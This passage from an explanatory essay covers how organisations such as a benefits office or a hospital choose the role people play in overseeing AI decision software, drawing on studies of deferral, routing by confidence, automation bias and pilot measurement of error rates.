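Reviewing all 10,000 claims at ten minutes each takes about 1,670 hours. If the software is wrong on 20 percent of claims, final decision-makers prevent 640 errors, or one for every 2.6 hours of review. If it is wrong on 5 percent, they prevent 10, or one for every 167 hours, which is about a month of one officer's working time.

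### Five questions the formula leaves out

Before relying on the totals, the office should ask these questions in order:

1. Is there time for a person to act?
2. Can somebody undo the result?
3. Does anyone have a right to a human decision?
4. Can the person check the machine's answer?
5. Will people need to do the work unaided?

The time available is the first thing to check because it can rule out a role completely. A person can make the final decision only if it can wait for them, and can serve as a backup supervisor only with enough warning to step in. Nobody can supervise an emergency brake, however good their judgment, because it has to act before they could respond.

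If people can undo a result, they can review it afterwards, so a low catch rate at the moment of decision matters less. But they must find the error while they can still undo it. For example, a system that keeps deleted files for thirty days doesn't help if someone notices a mistaken deletion after sixty.

A right to a human decision, based on law or fairness, can justify accepting more errors. The formula gives the number of extra errors. In the example at 5 percent, using people as final decision-makers instead of backup supervisors leads to 30 more wrong decisions in every 10,000. An office may reasonably accept these errors to give every claimant a hearing, but it should do so knowingly.

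The right to change an answer is of little use to someone who can't check it. A reviewer who overturns answers at random helps only if the machine is wrong more than half the time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people overseeing an automatic grading system had 20 minutes for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred narrower jobs, such as checking borderline cases or the kinds of answer the system tended to mark too generously. Giving reviewers less to check may therefore help more than telling them to be careful.

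Unaided skill comes last because the need for it seldom rules out a role. It usually means adding practice to the role, such as having officers decide some whole cases without the software, so that they can still handle appeals and breakdowns.

### Three tasks

| | An AI agent sorts a company's shared files | An office refuses housing benefit | A hospital treats a breathless patient |
|---|---|---|---|
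| Time to act | Too little to judge each move | Yes, the letter can wait | Minutes to hours |
| Undoing the result | Easy if the system keeps old copies | Partly, but the tenant may already have lost a home | Often impossible |
| Right to a human decision | No | Yes | Usually |
| Checking the answer | Easy, by looking in the folders | Possible in about ten minutes | Partly possible, from an examination and tests |
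| Unaided skill | Hardly needed | Needed for appeals and for review itself | Needed at the bedside and when systems fail |
| Role | Backup supervisor | Final decision-maker | Person with an aid |

The agent moves files faster than anyone can follow, so the supervisor relies mainly on the old copies for protection. The exception is permanent deletion, which the agent should do only after a person approves it.

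For housing benefit, the count of errors at 5 percent favours making the officer a backup supervisor. But the claimant's right to a hearing and the greater harm of a wrong refusal favour making the officer the final decision-maker, and these should outweigh the error count. In at least some cases, the officer should work out the entitlement before seeing the software's proposal, because only reviewing proposals may not maintain the skill needed to review them.

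The hospital is the hardest of the three. Doctors have to examine patients and explain treatment anyway, so an aid fits into their existing work. But if the software becomes accurate enough, letting doctors overrule it will make diagnoses worse on average. The hospital could then let the software make the final diagnosis where it has proved reliable, while the doctor and patient agree on a treatment.

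### Routing cases by confidence

An office can treat some claims differently from others. Suppose the software is wrong on 5 percent of the 10,000 claims overall and labels each of its decisions high-confidence or low-confidence. It is wrong on 140 (2 percent) of the 7,000 high-confidence claims and 360 (12 percent) of the 3,000 low-confidence ones. By the break-even rule, a reviewer needs a ratio above 49 to improve results on the high-confidence claims, but only above 7.3 on the low-confidence ones. Final decision-makers with a ratio of 20 should therefore see only the low-confidence claims.

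The office then sends out about 409 wrong decisions, compared with 490 when officers review everything and 460 with backup supervisors. It also needs 3,000 reviews instead of 10,000.

Computer scientists call a trained version of this idea learning to defer. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) presents a method for training a program both to answer and to decide when to pass the case to an expert. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) states the ideal rule, which is to pass on a case when the expert's chance of being right on it is at least as high as the machine's confidence in its best answer. If the software's confidence is 60 percent and officers get 80 percent of such claims right, an officer should decide. The software should decide if its confidence is 97 percent and officers get 90 percent right.

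The rule works only if the machine's confidence is accurate, meaning that it is right in 80 percent of the cases where it reports 80 percent confidence. Even then, no one sees the mistakes it makes with high confidence. The office would need to audit a random sample of the high-confidence claims to estimate how many of these mistakes there are.

### How routing changes the people who receive the cases

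Designers often assume that people will judge the cases routed to them as well as they would have without a machine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for written cases of respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. Each clinician did three cases without AI and six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the experimenters replaced every wrong prediction and a few right ones with a message that the model "defers to you".

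| On the conditions where the AI was wrong | Correct treatment decisions | Left untreated when treatment was needed | Treated when it wasn't needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI's prediction hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. When the AI showed no prediction for a disease, some clinicians may have taken that as a hint that the patient didn't have it, even though all of them had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. Clinicians who had used decision tools at work before hardly showed the effect, but they also differed from the others in age and training.

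This was close to a best case for routing, because the experimenters used the known diagnoses to identify the incorrect predictions, which no hospital could do. A hospital that used its doctors' unaided accuracy to estimate the benefit of routing would have overestimated it.

Routing also changes the mix of cases that people see. Software tends to have lower confidence on rare kinds of case, so it passes a disproportionate number of them to people. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) set three routing methods to each pass on about a tenth of a set of chest X-rays. The methods passed on between 38 and 48 percent of the images that showed a collapsed lung, the rarer class. The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxies that such a method had passed on. People whose set consisted mostly of one type made more mistakes on that type than people with a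 balanced set.

This differs from the familiar error of missing rare targets. Pesenti and colleagues think that people expect a mixture of answers and start to doubt themselves after a long run of the same one, as students do in a multiple-choice exam. An officer who receives almost only claims that deserve refusal might likewise start to approve some of them. Telling officers what mix to expect could help, though the experiment didn't test that.

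Researchers disagree about whether people should see an AI's uncertain predictions. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), telling people that the AI had declined to decide a case helped, but also showing them its uncertain prediction could make them less accurate. According to the paper, this may not hold for other tasks. In a later fact-checking experiment, showing the prediction made almost no difference.

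People's reliability can also change within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, was 83 percent in the early morning and 72 percent in the late morning. Their system tracks an expert's recent results and sends that expert fewer cases when accuracy drops. It did better than fixed routing on three tasks, but all of its experts were simulated. The system also needs quick feedback on whether the expert was right, which may take weeks in radiology, so a late-morning break would be easier to arrange there.

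### Different roles for different steps

Designers can also divide a task by step, as in the Swedish mammography trial. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) did this for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. Two naval experts tried one design in which the software proposed tasks and another in which it chose and carried them out. Neither was better throughout, so the researchers combined them, and two more experts assessed the combined design.

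In the combined design, the software gathers and interprets the sensor data and ranks the possible actions. Routine manoeuvres, such as keeping the boats apart, are automatic, but the operator can override them afterwards where physically possible. Sensitive actions require a decision from the operator, and planners can lock the most critical ones so that nobody can switch them to automatic during a mission. Four experts are far too few to show that the design is safe, but the principle that a person's level of control should depend on the action is sound.

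An action that van Tuijn and colleagues call "human-approved" can also go ahead when a visible countdown runs out, which makes the operator a backup supervisor for that action. If an action can't be undone, the countdown should end in cancellation.

Van Tuijn and colleagues acknowledge that an operator of a mixed design may lose track of which actions are automatic and wait for a request that never comes. A benefits office runs the same risk if software pays some claims automatically and holds others, so each claim on the officer's screen should show what will happen if the officer does nothing.

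### Methods based on the kind of task

The oldest well-known method is a list of what people and machines each do better. A US committee working on air traffic control drew it up in 1951, and it is now named after one member, Paul Fitts. It lists speed, consistency and exact memory as strengths of machines, and judgment and the ability to cope with variation as strengths of people. Critics have long complained that it encourages engineers to swap people and machines for each other without asking how they will work together. Such a list also goes out of date whenever machines improve.

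Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, sorts tasks by the reasoning they require and by how uncertain the situation is. Keeping an aircraft level is a skill-based task, which people perform almost automatically after practice. Finding the right procedure when a warning light comes on is a rule-based task. The captain who put an airliner down on the Hudson River in 2009 needed knowledge to judge whether the aircraft could reach an airport. Cummings places expertise above these three levels, and people gain it by dealing with many different failures. Skill-based tasks are the best candidates for automation if the sensors are reliable. Rule-based tasks are possible candidates, while tasks that require knowledge or expertise call for a person with a machine's help.

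Cummings's attention to uncertainty is still useful. Driving is mostly skill, but a driverless car may meet a police officer directing traffic by hand, and Cummings rightly saw that such situations would be difficult. But the ranking of tasks by the kind of reasoning they require is out of date. In 2014 Cummings considered knowledge-based reasoning beyond computers for the time being, and language models have since scored higher than doctors on written diagnoses. The kind of reasoning a task requires is no longer a good guide to a machine's error rate, so an office has to measure that rate.

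### A method based on measurement

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) measures how often people classify a statement correctly after seeing the AI's estimate of the chance that it is true, at each level of that estimate. The break-even rule can then be applied separately at each level, so that the AI decides where it would be correct more often by itself, and people decide where they do better after seeing the estimate.

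In the experiment, 1,501 people in the United States judged 30 statements each, with estimates from GPT-4o and a link to a web search. When the AI's estimate was 50 percent, it was no better than a coin toss, while people were right 62 percent of the time. When its estimate was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, people would have done better to follow it. The researchers used these results to design several arrangements and tested them on new participants.

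| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

Giving people the final say on every statement was slightly worse than leaving them out, and dividing the statements was better than either. The two ways of dividing them were statistically indistinguishable, so nearly all the benefit came from the division rather than the advice. People underused the advice mainly because they trusted their own judgment too much: 29 percent of the statements they called definitely false were true.

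A 2023 study of radiologists found that a hospital should usually assign a case either to a radiologist or to AI, and rarely to a radiologist working with AI, unless radiologists learn to use the AI's information better (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023).

Agarwal and colleagues also used the method to estimate how the best division changes as machines improve. They recalculated it for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access. The share of statements that should go to people fell from 45.5 percent to 13.9 percent, and the gain over using the AI alone fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. These results are predictions that assume people would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's. The 0.4-point gain is also smaller than the uncertainty about the right answers. When the researchers checked 20 of the new model's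 apparent errors, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

The participants were amateurs, so trained officers in a benefits office might improve on the software over a wider range of claims. The method also optimizes only for accuracy. It could include other measurable goals, but it cannot determine whether a claimant ought to have a hearing.

### Why a general rule can't replace a trial

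*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that no rule for combining a person's judgment with a machine's works everywhere, at least for yes-or-no questions where each party gives an accurate probability. Any fixed rule that is never worse than the less accurate party must in effect always follow the same party. Designers can get around this limit by learning something about how the two parties' errors are related, or by giving one party only the obvious cases. For example, a supervisor might step in only to stop a car from driving into floodwater.

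*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* suggests checking how far the person and the machine rely on the same information. An officer who reads the same form as the software may mistake their agreement for new evidence. In the formula, this overlap appears as a high w because the two tend to be wrong together. An office can reduce the overlap by giving officers information the software lacks, such as what the claimant says in a phone call.

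Other methods address factors besides accuracy. In *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025) propose that designers mark the points where someone has a choice of action and where responsibility for the consequences may lie. *Augmented cognition requires a psychologically sound human role* describes a method that lists the skills each human role requires and how people will acquire them. Both methods are sensible additions to a calculation of errors, but managers can't use them to estimate how many errors to expect.

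### Measuring w and u in a pilot

The trial of catch rates, which randomly assigns officers to one of the three designs or to no software, can also serve as a pilot for measuring w and u. It should use past claims whose correct answers the office knows. For each role, w is the share of claims with a wrong final decision among those the software gets wrong, and u is the same share among those it gets right.

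Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding standards for oversight: people can take over when the machine fails, they can detect its errors, or people and machine together do better than either alone. Many oversight programmes measure only how often people catch the machine's errors, which tests the second standard. To test the third, they must also count the correct answers that people change to wrong ones.

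It is hard to estimate w when good software makes few errors. In 1,000 claims at an error rate of 5 percent, the software gets about 50 wrong. If 30 of those stay wrong, the estimate of w is 0.6, but the true value could plausibly lie between 0.46 and 0.74. The office could plant more wrong proposals, but officers would then probably catch a larger share than in ordinary work. A longer pilot at close to the normal error rate is better, if the office can run one.

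In the invented example at 5 percent, final decision-makers correct 200 errors and introduce 190, a difference of 10. Even with all 10,000 claims, chance could move that difference by more than 30 in either direction. When the results for two roles are this close, the office should use the other questions to choose between them.

The office should also check its prediction before relying on it. Agarwal and colleagues designed their arrangements from one group's results and tested them on another group, and all five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the actual results. The office could estimate w and u from half of its officers, predict the number of wrong decisions in each role, and compare those predictions with the other half's results.

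### When to reconsider

A new version of the software is the most obvious reason to revisit the choice of role. The office can find the new m in an afternoon by running the same test claims through the new version. It should also repeat a small part of the pilot with officers, because a better version may make fewer but more plausible mistakes, which could change w and u.

Software can also get worse without being changed. Gaube and colleagues warn of drift, a decline in a model's performance over time. If parliament changes the rules on housing benefit in April, the error rate of software trained on last year's claims may rise from 5 to 20 percent within a month, which would change the best role in the example. The office should also reconsider the role when it shortens the time for each claim or when many experienced officers leave.

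An office can turn officers who use an aid into backup supervisors by changing a setting, but changing them back is slower. Two years later, the officers may no longer be able to assess a claim in ten minutes, and the recruits among them may never have learned how. So before making the change, the office should work out how many officers it would need if the software had to be switched off, and keep at least that many practised at assessing claims.
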